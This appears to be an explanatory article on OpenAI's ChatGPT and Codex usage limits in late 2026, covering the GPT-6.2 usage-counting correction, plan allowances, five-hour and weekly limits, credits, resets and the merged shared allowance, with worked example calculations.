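Someone who could complete 100 similar Astra tasks on their allowance in the launch week could therefore complete about 71 after the correction, a fall of 29%, not 40%. The summary of SmartHome Kompass's German article *OpenAI: Astra und Sol zählten falsch, Limits sinken* (2026) wrongly described the allowance as lasting 40% less time with Astra. That would leave enough for only 60 tasks, with each using 1.67 times as much as before. The article itself gives the figure correctly.

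The correction also reduced how much work subscribers partway through a week could do with their remaining allowance. A subscriber with half of the weekly allowance left could do only as much on Astra as 36% would have covered the day before. OpenAI did not take back any allowance for earlier tasks.

#### The correction and the published rates

OpenAI listed the same credit rates for GPT-6.2 on 21 November, before the correction, as on 1 December. The mistake therefore affected how OpenAI deducted usage from plans, not the prices on its rate card. The allowance may match the rate card now that OpenAI has fixed the mistake, but OpenAI has not said so.

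The correction is also separate from the merger of ChatGPT and Codex limits. It took effect before December, and the 40% and 25% figures compare one week in November with the next, not the shared allowance with the limits it replaces. The higher usage will still apply under the shared allowance whenever a subscriber uses the two models in Work or Codex. It may also apply to reasoning in Chat, because Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Sol has powered regular Chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers since 23 November.

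OpenAI has made changes in subscribers' favour in the same way. In July, Willison (2026) quoted a post by Sottiaux announcing changes that would make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, so the same work would use less of the allowance. The amount of work a subscriber's allowance covers can therefore change from one week to the next even if its stated size stays the same.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), Sottiaux said that even after the correction, an allowance would last longer with the GPT-6.2 models than with the models they replaced, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The credit rates support this for Astra. The long coding task above would use 137.5 credits on GPT-6 Astra and 85 on GPT-6.2 Astra, mainly because cached input uses far fewer credits on the newer model. By that measure, a subscriber who moved from the old Astra to the new one still gets more from the allowance than before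 17 November, though less than in the launch week.

The evidence for Sol is weaker. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol have identical rates, so the newer model can make an allowance last longer only if it uses fewer tokens or if OpenAI counts its tokens differently for plans. Sottiaux said the new models produced better results with fewer output tokens, The News International reported. But OpenAI's average per message, rounded to whole credits, is about 4 for both versions, so any saving is probably modest.

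## Allowance sizes and reset periods on each plan

OpenAI has not published a token total for any plan. It gives prices and ranks some plans by how much usage they include, so a subscriber can learn that Pro 200 ($200 a month) includes more than Pro 100 ($100 a month), but not how much more.

| Plan | Price per month | Size of the allowance | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
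| Plus | $20 | Smaller than any Pro plan's | Yes | Yes |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Between Plus and Pro 200 | None since July, but no lasting promise | Yes |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Between Pro 100 and Pro 500 | No, and OpenAI has promised not to bring it back | Yes |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Largest of the Pro plans | Not stated | Not stated, but likely |
| Business, Standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | Smaller than Premium | Yes, by implication | Not stated, but likely |
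| Business, Premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | Larger than Standard | No | Not stated, but likely |

The Pro prices and ranking come from OpenAI's guide to the Pro plans, and the Plus price comes from Tbreak. On its pricing page, OpenAI describes a Premium seat as "more usage than standard, with no 5-hour limit", which implies that Standard seats have a five-hour limit. The page doesn't mention weekly limits, but OpenAI warned in May that they might apply to Business in addition to the five-hour limit.

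Pro 100 is the hardest plan to classify. OpenAI exempted it from the five-hour limit in August, but only for "the upcoming months". In its current guide, OpenAI tells people moving from Pro 200 to Pro 100 that their "shorter usage window" is tracked separately from the weekly one. That sentence was not in the version from around the launch of Pro 500, so it is probably not left over from the spring, when every Pro plan had a five-hour limit. Pro 100 may have a short limit again, or OpenAI may track short-term usage without capping it.

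Moving to a smaller plan partway through a week can leave a subscriber with no remaining allowance, because OpenAI counts the usage from earlier that week against the new, smaller allowance. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, someone who has used 80 units moves to a plan with a weekly allowance of 60 and has 0% remaining.

### Message estimates and multiples of Plus

OpenAI has not published the size of the allowance, only estimates of how many Codex messages a plan covers. According to Begeek's *Le piège de GPT-6 Astra se cache dans vos quotas* (2026), OpenAI estimated in September that Plus covered about 5 to 45 messages with Astra for tasks run on the subscriber's own computer. OpenAI gives the same range for a Standard Business seat over five hours, so the two plans probably have five-hour allowances of about the same size. Both estimates are for Codex alone and do not show how much of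 the allowance Codex and Chat would use combined.

In May, OpenAI published estimates for more plans. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were then its main Codex models.

| Plan in May 2026 | GPT-5.5 messages in five hours | GPT-5.4 messages in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | 15–80 | 20–100 |
| Business | 15–80 | 20–100 |
| Pro, $100 | 80–400 | 100–500 |
| Pro, $200 | 300–1,600 | 400–2,000 |

These numbers are out of date, but they show how OpenAI scaled its plans at the time. Excluding temporary promotions, the $100 plan had about five times the usage of Plus, and the $200 plan had about 20 times. OpenAI advertised them as "5x" and "20x", labels that many websites still repeat.

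The labels were confusing even when they were new. The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits* reported in April that "5x" was the $100 plan's normal allowance, while the $200 plan's "20x" already included a temporary doubling. Many users assumed the promotion would double both numbers, to 10 and 40. Thibault Sottiaux explained that the plans then offered at least 10 and 20 times the usage of Plus, and The Decoder expected they could fall to 5 and 10 when the promotion ended on 31 May. By May, however, OpenAI had made 20 times permanent on the $200 plan, and it offered 25 times on the five-hour limit until the end of the month.

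Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro*, which its publisher checked against OpenAI's pages in October, found that OpenAI no longer published the "5x/20x" multiples for Pro or a fixed number of messages for the Pro option in Chat. OpenAI changed the allowances again at the end of October, so no current source supports the claim that Pro 200 offers 20 times as much as Plus.

### An outside estimate in dollars

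FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) estimates the dollar value of Codex's usage limits. With each request, Codex records the percentage of each limit that the subscriber has used. FinOps LLM compared these percentages with what the same requests would have cost through OpenAI's API, which charges developers by the token. For example, if requests that would have cost $6.70 use 10% of the weekly limit, the whole week is worth $67.

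That was the median for Plus from August to late September, across 27 weekly periods. A subscriber who used the full allowance every week would get usage worth about $290 a month at API prices for $20. Few people do, and API prices differ from OpenAI's computing costs, so the figure does not show that OpenAI loses money on Plus.

FinOps LLM also estimated about $335 a week for the $100 Pro plan and $1,340 for the $200 plan. It calculated these figures by multiplying the Plus figure by 5 and 20 rather than measuring them, and noted that they would hold only if the weekly limits scaled the same way as the five-hour limits. The estimate for the $100 plan is out of date because OpenAI doubled that plan's allowance a month later.

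The measurement for Plus is more useful because OpenAI has not announced a change to that plan's Work and Codex allowance since then. But the measurement covers only Codex, and the models have changed, so a dollar of API usage may now buy a different amount of work.

### How the five-hour and weekly limits work together

On a plan with both limits, every task counts against both, and the subscriber can continue only while some of each remains. The amount available at any moment is therefore the smaller of the two remainders:

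**Available now = the smaller of (five-hour allowance left, weekly allowance left)**

Suppose a Plus subscriber has a weekly limit of 100 units and a five-hour limit of 20 (OpenAI has not published the real sizes or their ratio). The subscriber starts a large coding task at 9:00 on Monday and uses all 20 units by 10:30. They still have 80 units for the week, but they cannot use any until 14:00 unless they buy credits or have a saved reset.

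If the subscriber then uses up the five-hour allowance twice on Monday, twice on Tuesday and once on Wednesday, the weekly allowance runs out too:

| Time | Five-hour allowance left | Weekly allowance left | Can the subscriber continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Monday, 10:30 | 0 | 80 | Not until 14:00 |
| Monday, 14:00 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| Wednesday, 10:30 | 0 | 0 | Not until the following Monday |
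| Wednesday, 14:00 | 20 | 0 | Not until the following Monday |

According to FinOps LLM, the five-hour limit resets five hours after the period opens, so the hours are clock time rather than time spent working. Someone who reaches the limit after half an hour has to wait four and a half hours, while someone who reaches it just before the period ends hardly waits. Spreading the same work more evenly can avoid the wait.

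The weekly limit can reset on different days for subscribers on the same plan. FinOps LLM found that a new week starts with the subscriber's first Codex request after the previous week ends, and lasts about seven days. For example, a subscriber whose week ends during a holiday and who next uses Codex on a Thursday starts a new week that Thursday. OpenAI notes that using a saved reset that covers both limits also changes the weekly reset date.

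The five-hour limit can stop people from using their whole weekly allowance, even though it does not reduce the allowance itself. For example, a subscriber with the same limits who codes only on Saturdays, from 9:00 to 19:00, can use 20 units from 9:00 and another 20 from 14:00. They finish the day with 60 units that they may never use. Without the five-hour limit, they could have used all 100. Someone who works a little every day might not notice the limit.

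### Why OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit and then restored it

OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit on Work and Codex on 13 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*. It had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, a more efficient model. For the next six weeks, subscribers had only the weekly limit. OpenAI also reset weekly usage early several times to mark milestones such as another million active users, as 9to5Mac reported, so heavy users could get more than one weekly allowance in a week.

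On 24 August, Sottiaux announced that the limit would return for Plus the next day, after an earlier postponement. Sottiaux gave two reasons, which Tbreak quotes in full. The limit would "smoothen the load on our compute", letting OpenAI keep weekly usage generous. It would also help the many casual and new Plus users who "accidentally eat through their whole weeks usage and then are confused".

The first reason for the five-hour limit is to reduce peaks in demand. If many subscribers use a week's allowance on Monday morning, OpenAI needs enough computing capacity to serve them all then, and some of it sits idle afterward. A five-hour limit caps how much each person can use at once, so the same capacity can support a larger weekly total. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish any figures on load, and it did not raise the weekly limit when it restored the five-hour one.

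The second reason fits Pro's exemption better, since people who pay $100 or more a month are less likely to be new or casual users. Preventing peaks does not explain the exemption, because a Pro subscriber can use far more computing power in one session than a Plus subscriber, although there are presumably fewer Pro subscribers. OpenAI probably had a commercial motive too, since the exemption gives Plus subscribers a reason to upgrade, and OpenAI now advertises it as a benefit of Premium seats on Business.

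To soften the change, OpenAI reset the weekly usage of all affected accounts on 25 August. Notebookcheck reported that the next scheduled reset was 1 September. Gangwar (2026), in *Bad news*, read Sottiaux's post as leaving open the possibility of a five-hour limit for Pro in a couple of months. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, OpenAI committed on 29 September not to reintroduce the limit on Pro 200.

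### Whether both limits continue under the shared allowance

OpenAI has not directly said whether the five-hour and weekly limits will apply to the shared allowance. Its Help Center article about the change says that subscribers will see their combined remaining usage and "reset times" in Settings, but not how long the periods between resets will be.

The evidence suggests that both limits will stay. OpenAI advertises Premium seats as having no five-hour limit in the same plan description that announces the shared limit for December, which would be an odd selling point if Standard seats were about to lose the five-hour limit too. TechRadar also reported on 1 December that Plus subscribers were complaining about how fast their five-hour allowance ran out. One had used a quarter of it in seven minutes. At that pace, the allowance would run out after 28 minutes, leaving a wait of about four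 and a half hours.

TechRadar said these subscribers were already on the shared allowance. If so, Plus still has a five-hour limit after the merger. But some of them may still have been on the older Work and Codex allowance, which had the same limit. The complaints also came after OpenAI corrected how GPT-6.2 used the allowance, so they are poor evidence of whether the merger itself made the five-hour allowance smaller.

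A shared five-hour limit would matter most to Plus subscribers who use both Codex and Chat. Someone who reached the limit in Codex at 10:30 would have to use Instant for a hard question in Chat or wait until the afternoon. A Pro 200 subscriber would not face this wait, but a week of heavy coding could still leave them without reasoning in Chat for several days.

### The Pro 200 cut that OpenAI cancelled

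In September, OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan. It reopened them on 29 September, the day of its developer conference, with half the previous Work and Codex allowance at the same price. It also launched Pro 500 that day.

OpenAI offered to let existing Pro 200 subscribers keep the higher allowance through 29 October, after which they would move to the lower one. The offer covered anyone whose subscription was active at some point between 22 September and 10 a.m. Pacific Time on 29 September. OpenAI emailed the people affected.

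OpenAI explained that the lower allowance reflected its "increasingly efficient models". There was some basis for this, since its credit rates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are at most half those for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the allowance follows those rates, a subscriber who switched to a newer Sol could do about the same work with half the allowance. But the argument doesn't apply to subscribers who wanted to use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of September and which costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would also have kept all the savings from efficiency, while subscribers continued to pay $200.

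OpenAI raised its usage limits after a month of complaints from subscribers, on the day the old allowance was due to expire. Sottiaux wrote on X on 29 October (30 October in Asia) that OpenAI was "doubling all usage limits for all Pro 100/200/500 tiers and Business Premium", effective that day. According to McNeal, Sottiaux added that OpenAI had heard the feedback and would not reduce Pro 200.

Long-standing Pro 200 subscribers received no increase, though the announcement sounded more generous. According to OpenAI's guide to the Pro plans, only the lower allowance on Pro 200 doubled. The weekly message limits for the Pro option in Chat followed a separate rule.

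| Plan | Work and Codex allowance | Weekly limit for the Pro option in Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | Unchanged | Option not included |
| Pro 100 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Pro 200, existing higher allowance | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pro 200, lower allowance | Doubled to match the higher one | Raised to match the higher one |
| Pro 500 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Business, Standard seat | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
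| Business, Premium seat | Doubled | Not stated |

OpenAI applied the increase to existing subscribers automatically, without waiting for their next renewal. It warned that a larger allowance did not guarantee twice as many completed tasks.

The increase also changed how the Pro plans compare. In May, the $200 plan included four times as much usage as the $100 plan for twice the price, based on OpenAI's standard multiples, which exclude the temporary doubling on the $100 plan. If that ratio still applied to the higher allowance in October, it fell to two when OpenAI doubled the $100 plan's allowance, and the two plans now offer the same usage per dollar.

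*ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some Plus subscribers asked why OpenAI had left them out again. Its headline suggested that free resets might be ending, after Sottiaux joked that OpenAI had "graduated" from constantly resetting limits to supplying tokens. Less than a month later, OpenAI gave subscribers another free reset to apologize for the GPT-6.2 mistake.

Dobler (2026), in *OpenAI legt die Nutzungslimits von ChatGPT und Codex zusammen*, reported the plan for a shared allowance on 1 November, three days after Sottiaux's post. Pro 100, Pro 500 and Premium subscribers therefore had their larger Work and Codex allowance for only about a month before December, which affects any comparison between the old and new limits.

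Suppose that in mid-October a Pro 100 subscriber had 100 units for Work and Codex and used another 50 units' worth of reasoning in Chat, which had its own limits. Doubling the Work and Codex allowance raised the subscriber's total from 150 units to 250 in November. If the shared allowance in December is 200 units, it is a third more than the mid-October total but a fifth less than the November total.

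This problem does not arise for Plus, whose Work and Codex allowance OpenAI left unchanged in October. That unchanged allowance also makes it less likely that OpenAI doubled the other allowances to make room for Chat, since Plus subscribers will have to fit their Chat reasoning into the shared allowance too.

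## Checking usage and continuing after the limit

OpenAI says the Settings → Usage page in ChatGPT will show subscribers their combined remaining usage for ChatGPT and Codex, with reset times. On 5 December, OpenAI's guide to Astra still described the page as covering only Work and Codex. The details below therefore come from the older allowance, and OpenAI may change some of them when it adds Chat.

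### What subscribers can see

On Plus and Pro, the Usage page shows the remaining allowance, the reset times and any credit balance. If a plan has two limits, subscribers can check which one they have reached. Usage appears as a percentage, which can be either the share used or the share left, so OpenAI advises people to read the label beside it. The reset time is sometimes an estimate. According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, it can change until the new usage period starts.

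OpenAI's list of what the page shows does not include a total in tokens or a token count for each request. If the remaining allowance falls from 60% to 55% during a task, the subscriber knows that the task used 5% of the full allowance, but not how many tokens it used. TechRadar reported that users wanted more transparency about how OpenAI calculates their usage, and that they had no clear way to see how much work a token would cover.

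The Codex desktop app has more detail, under Settings → Usage & billing → Analytics. Subscribers can see the credits they have used over time, grouped by product, and the models they used. A list called Top chats, where available, ranks recent chats by credits used and breaks each one down by model, reasoning effort and speed. The list includes only chats on that device, and each total covers the whole chat, even if the subscriber has selected a shorter period for the charts. In a terminal, the command `/usage` opens the usage options.

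OpenAI already shows token counts to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop* describes a history that separates uncached input, cached input and output, but leaves out regular Chat. Unless OpenAI adds Chat to the Codex app's analytics, Plus and Pro subscribers will see their shared allowance fall after a long conversation but won't find that conversation listed there.

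Subscribers also can't expect much help from customer support. OpenAI's Astra guide says Support cannot investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit sooner than expected. OpenAI's guide to the Pro plans, an older page, offers an investigation if OpenAI counted usage incorrectly. But a subscriber would struggle to show that it had, because the Usage page doesn't distinguish a counting mistake, like the one OpenAI corrected in November, from a task that needed more tokens.

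### What Business administrators can see

Administrators of a Business workspace have had a Workspace analytics page since April. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, the page shows the number of active users, messages sent and credits spent, and a table lists each member's seat type, messages and credits. Administrators can view periods from a week to a year. In May, OpenAI added Codex analytics to the administrators' console, including tokens, credits and the models people use.

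These pages help an administrator see who is spending the workspace's credits. They are less useful for predicting who will run out next, because OpenAI does not list each member's remaining allowance among the figures. Workspace owners can also download usage reports and set alerts for credit spending.

### Whether ChatGPT falls back to Instant

Instant chat continues after the shared allowance runs out, but it is less clear what happens to conversations already using reasoning. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, repeats a claim that these conversations switch to Instant but that ChatGPT may still select a more capable model for requests that need substantial reasoning.

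If this were literally true, subscribers could get around the limit and keep getting reasoning for free by asking hard questions. The claim follows a description of Auto, so its second half may describe how Auto works while some allowance remains.

Another explanation is that Instant may be the only fallback left, now that one allowance covers everything above it. Before the merger, the model that took over in Chat at a limit was not always a basic one. According to OpenAI, when a Pro 200 subscriber reached the weekly limit for the Pro option, ChatGPT switched to GPT-5.6 with Medium reasoning.

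On Business, Instant can switch to reasoning automatically, so a stronger model could still answer after the limit if the workspace pays for it with credits. OpenAI says members can avoid this by adjusting "Higher intelligence" under Settings → General. Plus and Pro subscribers don't have that setting on the web and have to use the model picker.

OpenAI has not published a fallback rule for the shared allowance, so the discrepancy remains.

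### Waiting, upgrading or buying more

Users who reach the limit on anything above Instant can wait, upgrade or buy credits, according to OpenAI's Help Center article. OpenAI's pages on Work and Codex add two kinds of reset, which some subscribers can use to restore their allowance early.

| Choice | Who can use it | Cost | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Everyone | Free | At the reset time in Settings |
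| Upgrade | Anyone below the top plan or seat | The price of the larger plan or seat | Not stated |
| Buy credits | Plus and Pro accounts that see the option; Business through a workspace owner | Probably about 4 cents a credit | Once included usage runs out |
| Use a saved reset | Subscribers who have received one | Free | Immediately |
| Buy a reset | Some Plus and Pro accounts | Shown at checkout | As soon as payment succeeds |

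The wait can last a few hours or several days, depending on which limit the subscriber has reached. Switching to a model that uses less of the allowance does not help at that point, because all the models share the same allowance.

Plus and Pro subscribers can see the available upgrades under Settings → My Plan. Moving from Plus to Pro 100 costs another $80 a month. It also removes the five-hour limit for now, according to OpenAI's Astra guide, which lists no such limit on any Pro plan. OpenAI doesn't state how soon the larger allowance becomes available or how much of it a new Pro subscriber gets in the first week. When someone moves to a smaller plan, OpenAI subtracts earlier usage. If it does the same for upgrades, a subscriber who has used 100 units on Plus and moves to a plan with 500 would have 400 left that week.

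#### Credits on Plus and Pro

Credits on personal plans pay for Codex, Work and ChatGPT's features for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. OpenAI's guide to these credits does not list reasoning in Chat, so a Plus subscriber who uses up the shared allowance might be able to pay for more coding but not for more reasoning in Chat. OpenAI may add Chat later, but its announcement says only that credits will work for "eligible features".

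OpenAI's guide doesn't list a price per credit. In *ChatGPT codex usage*, an older thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user wrote that the minimum purchase was 1,000 credits for $40, or 4 cents each. OpenAI's dollar rates for Enterprise customers imply the same price, so that figure is probably still about right, though the minimum may have changed. At 4 cents per credit, the long coding task in the earlier example would cost $3.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra and 85 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol.

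Subscribers buy credits from the Usage page or the Codex app. Unused credits expire after 12 months. OpenAI does not normally refund credits, but it may refund unused ones after a billing error, unauthorised activity or a confirmed service failure.

ChatGPT uses the plan's allowance first and then draws on the credit balance, so someone with credits left over from an earlier purchase could start spending them while hardly noticing. Subscribers can also turn on automatic reload, which buys more credits when the balance falls below a minimum they choose. In OpenAI's example, a subscriber with 40 credits turns it on with a minimum of 100 and a target of 500, and ChatGPT may immediately buy 460 credits. That would cost about $18 at 4 cents each. Subscribers can cap monthly spending on automatic purchases, but the cap does not apply to credits they buy manually.

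#### Saved and purchased resets

A saved reset, which OpenAI calls a "banked" reset, is a free reset that a subscriber can use at any time before it expires. A full reset restores both the five-hour and weekly allowances on Plus and Standard Business seats, and the weekly allowance on Pro. Subscribers can use a saved reset from the desktop app, the web or a terminal, but not from the mobile app. At least one of the allowances it covers must have less than 80% left.

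Some Plus and Pro subscribers can also buy a reset. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that the purchase restores both allowances at once, and that a new week starts with the subscriber's next request in Work or Codex. The purchase brings the next weekly allowance forward rather than adding an extra one. If the allowance would have returned on Monday, buying a reset the Wednesday before gains five days, while buying it on Sunday gains one. OpenAI shows the price at checkout and generally doesn't refund these purchases.

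The choice between a reset and credits depends on how much work the subscriber has left. FinOps LLM estimated that a week of Codex on Plus was worth about $67 at API prices. OpenAI's credit rates appear to follow its API prices, so the same usage would probably cost roughly that much in credits. A reset priced below that would probably be cheaper for someone about to use most of another week's allowance. For one unfinished task, credits would usually cost less, unless the minimum purchase is large.

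OpenAI says both kinds of reset restore Work and Codex usage. If Chat draws on the same allowance, a reset should restore reasoning in Chat too, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Tasks that are still running

OpenAI does not explain what happens to a running Work or Codex task when a Plus or Pro subscriber's included allowance runs out. If the subscriber has credits, the task can presumably continue on those, since eligible usage moves to the credit balance automatically.

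The rules for credits suggest that OpenAI often lets running tasks finish after credits run out. A task can start while the balance is positive and end after other tasks have used up the credits, leaving the balance below zero. The subscriber's next purchase covers that shortfall first. OpenAI also says that in Enterprise and Edu workspaces that have blocked extra spending, requests in progress may finish after the credits are gone.

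Relying on this for a long job would be risky because OpenAI doesn't specify whether a "request" means the whole task or a single call to the model. If it means a single call, Codex could stop with half the files changed and the tests not yet run. OpenAI recommends checking the Usage page before a large task. Splitting the task into stages that each leave the project in a working state would also limit the damage.

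### Credits and spending controls on Business

Each member of a Business workspace uses the allowance for their own seat first, and a banner appears when it runs out. If the workspace has bought credits and its spending controls permit, the member can continue on the workspace's shared credit balance. Otherwise the feature stops working until the allowance resets or a workspace owner adds credits. Members cannot buy resets, but they can use saved ones.

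Only owners can buy credits or manage automatic reload, according to OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business*. Both owners and administrators can set separate monthly credit limits for Standard and Premium seats and make exceptions for individuals.

None of these limits applies until someone sets it, and automatic reload has no monthly maximum if the owner leaves that field blank. A workspace that turns on automatic reload and changes nothing else has no fixed limit on its spending, so one member running large tasks on Astra could trigger repeated charges.

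Business credits last for 12 months, but those bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 expire after 180 days. Business credits also cover more than personal-plan credits do, including deep research and reasoning in Chat. Some older workspaces have Codex-only seats, which need credits from the first use. OpenAI stopped selling these seats to Business customers on 24 June, according to an update to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026).

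### Two users at the same limit

Suppose a Plus subscriber and a colleague with a Standard Business seat both reach their weekly limits on Wednesday afternoon. Each has a Codex task that would take about 40 credits to finish, and both allowances reset on Monday.

The Plus subscriber opens Settings → Usage and sees that the weekly allowance is at zero. They can still ask everyday questions in Instant. If they have a saved reset, they can use it to finish the task at no cost. If not, they would need about $1.60 worth of credits (40), but they may have to spend $40. They would then have 960 credits left to use over the next year. They could also look up the price of a reset or upgrade to Pro 100. If they need a reasoned answer in Chat before Monday, credits may not help, so they would need a reset or an upgrade.

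The Business user sees a banner, and the task can continue on the workspace's credits. The workspace has 500 credits, and an administrator has limited each Standard seat to 100 a month. Continuing the task uses 40 credits, which leaves this user 60 for the rest of the month. They can spend some of those on reasoning in Chat, at the pre-merger price of 10 credits a message. A second coding task that needs 85 credits would exceed their limit, even though the workspace has 460 left. They would have to ask an administrator for a higher limit or wait until Monday, when their own allowance returns.

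## Whether subscribers get less for the same price

On 25 November 2026, Jose Antonio Lanz wrote in Decrypt, a news site best known for covering cryptocurrency, that advanced ChatGPT conversations would now compete with coding tasks for the shared allowance, and that paying subscribers' limits could fall drastically.

Codex and reasoning in Chat draw on the same allowance, so using one leaves less for the other. Whether limits fall depends on how large OpenAI makes the shared allowance. Nobody's total will shrink if OpenAI adds the old Chat limit to the old Work and Codex limit. But if it moves Chat into the existing Work and Codex allowance without enlarging it, people who use Chat heavily alongside Work or Codex will get less for the same price.

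### Decrypt's evidence

According to AiSeek, Decrypt cited a usage guide estimating that Plus subscribers may get as few as five Astra messages in five hours. OpenAI's guide to Astra does give that number, as the low end of a range from 5 to 45. But the estimate covers only Work and Codex, under an allowance that excludes Chat, so it can't show how large the shared allowance will be. Plus subscribers also can't select Astra in Chat.

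Five messages is also the guide's estimate for very large jobs on the most expensive general-purpose model. For GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the guide gives 350 to 3,000, about 70 times as many.

The number is better evidence that Chat and Codex will compete for usage. A Plus subscriber who gave Codex five large Astra tasks before lunch used to have their full reasoning allowance in Chat left for the afternoon. If five such tasks use up the five-hour allowance, and the shared allowance keeps that limit, the subscriber would have no reasoning left in Chat until the reset.

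Decrypt also asked OpenAI whether the shared allowance would match the old limits added together or leave subscribers with less for their money. OpenAI had not replied when the article went online, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. A spokesperson answered TechCrunch that day, but the published replies are about how often people will reach their limits and do not answer Decrypt's question.

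### A before-and-after calculation

Suppose a plan used to include 40 units a week of reasoning in Chat and 100 units a week of Work and Codex, where a unit is the same amount of computing in each product. Someone who used up both limits got 140 units a week.

| Subscriber | Most they could use before | Shared allowance of 140 | Shared allowance of 120 | Shared allowance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
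| Uses both fully | 140 | No change | 14% less | 29% less |
| Uses only Work and Codex | 100 | 40% more | 20% more | No change |
| Uses only Chat | 40 | 250% more | 200% more | 150% more |

Most people fall somewhere between these cases. Let *c* be the units someone wants for Chat, *w* the units they want for Work and Codex, and *S* the size of the shared allowance. They can do everything they want if:

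**Before: *c* ≤ 40 and *w* ≤ 100**

**After: *c* + *w* ≤ *S***

With *S* at 140, anyone who stayed within both old limits also stays within the new one. With *S* at 100, a subscriber who uses 30 units in Chat and 60 in Codex is unaffected, but one who uses 30 and 90 has to give up 20 of their 120 units, a sixth of their usage. OpenAI has not ruled out setting *S* below 100, in which case even a developer who never opened Chat could get less usage than before.

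Extra allowance only helps people who were reaching a limit, so the gains in the table are less valuable than they look. A Chat user who needed 15 of their 40 units is no better off with 140. The losses, however, affect people who were using the allowance they paid for.

Separate limits also automatically reserved some usage for Chat. Even with a shared allowance of 140, a subscriber who leaves Codex running on a large project could use all 140 units there and have no reasoning left in Chat. They could avoid this by stopping Codex at 100, but they would have to watch the Usage page. OpenAI hasn't announced a way to reserve part of the allowance for Chat.

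### How much OpenAI's replies promise

OpenAI says in its Help Center article that it expects most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. The spokesperson repeated this to TechCrunch and added that a small fraction of the heaviest users might hit their limits sooner. Both statements could be true even if the shared allowance were far smaller than the old limits combined, because most subscribers probably use only a small part of their limits.

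In a hypothetical group of 1,000 subscribers on the plan above, 900 use 30 units a week across Chat, Work and Codex, 70 use 90 units and 30 use 130.

| Weekly use before | Subscribers | Shared allowance of 140 | Shared allowance of 100 | Shared allowance of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 900 | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| 90 units | 70 | No loss | No loss | Lose 33% |
| 130 units | 30 | No loss | Lose 23% | Lose 54% |

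An allowance of 60 is less than half of the old total, yet 90% of these subscribers would not notice the cut. OpenAI could truthfully tell them that most users were unaffected, even though the people who lost half their usage could accurately call the cut drastic.

OpenAI's forecast also covers only how often people wait, not how long they wait or how much they get done. A developer who runs out of Codex every Friday and waits until Monday waits once a week. If the shared allowance runs out on Wednesday instead, they still wait once a week, but for two days longer and without reasoning in Chat. Someone who switches to Instant or a lower reasoning level to save usage might never wait, but would still get less than before.

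The spokesperson's warning about heavy users is more informative than the reassurance. If the shared allowance were at least as large as the two old limits combined, and OpenAI counted usage the same way, nobody doing the same work would run out sooner. So either the total is smaller on at least some plans, or some kinds of use will count for more than they did. Either way, some subscribers will get less for the same price, though the warning doesn't show how much less.

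The subscribers most at risk of getting less are those who combine a lot of reasoning in Chat with a lot of Work or Codex, such as a developer who discusses a design at High for an hour and then has Codex build it. Free Press Journal describes them as people who often use ChatGPT for both casual conversations and demanding work, which is slightly off because casual conversations in Instant don't count toward the shared allowance.

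#### Efficiency gains

OpenAI's spokesperson also said the company would keep improving efficiency so that subscribers could get more out of their plans, Sunil reported. If the total fell from 140 units to 100, these improvements would have to cut the usage of each task by 29% for a subscriber to do the same amount of work. If it fell to 120, they would have to cut it by 14%.

At OpenAI's credit rates, the long coding task described earlier uses 38% fewer credits on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra. A subscriber who switched to the newer model could therefore lose 29% of their allowance and still complete slightly more of these tasks.

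But subscribers would have had the more efficient model without the merger too, so the fair comparison is between the shared allowance and the old limits with the same models. If the efficiency gain only offsets a smaller allowance, subscribers can do as much as before, but less than they could have done with the new model under the old limits. OpenAI used efficiency to justify halving the Pro 200 allowance in September, and subscribers objected until it backed down.

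The merger helps subscribers in one way, because an allowance measured in tokens lasts longer as soon as a model needs fewer tokens per answer. When OpenAI counted Chat messages, a more efficient model saved OpenAI money but gave subscribers no extra messages unless OpenAI raised the limit.

### Who gains when OpenAI counts tokens

The calculation above treats a unit of Chat as a fixed amount of computing, but the old limits counted every message equally, however much computing it took. Keverenge pointed out that when usage is counted in tokens, a simple question could use much less of the allowance than a long document.

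Two subscribers might each send 100 messages a week to GPT-6.2 Sol with reasoning turned on. One asks short questions, and the other asks one question about each of 100 different 100-page reports. Their messages used to count equally against the Chat limit. At OpenAI's credit rates for Work and Codex, the short questions would use about 85 credits and the report questions about 400 (assuming 65,000 tokens to read and 3,000 to generate per report). The second subscriber would use nearly five times as much of the shared allowance.

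People who use only Chat gain in every case of the hypothetical example, because even the smallest shared allowance is larger than their old 40 units. They could lose on the real Plus plan, because the old Chat limit there may have been worth much more than 40% of the Work and Codex allowance.

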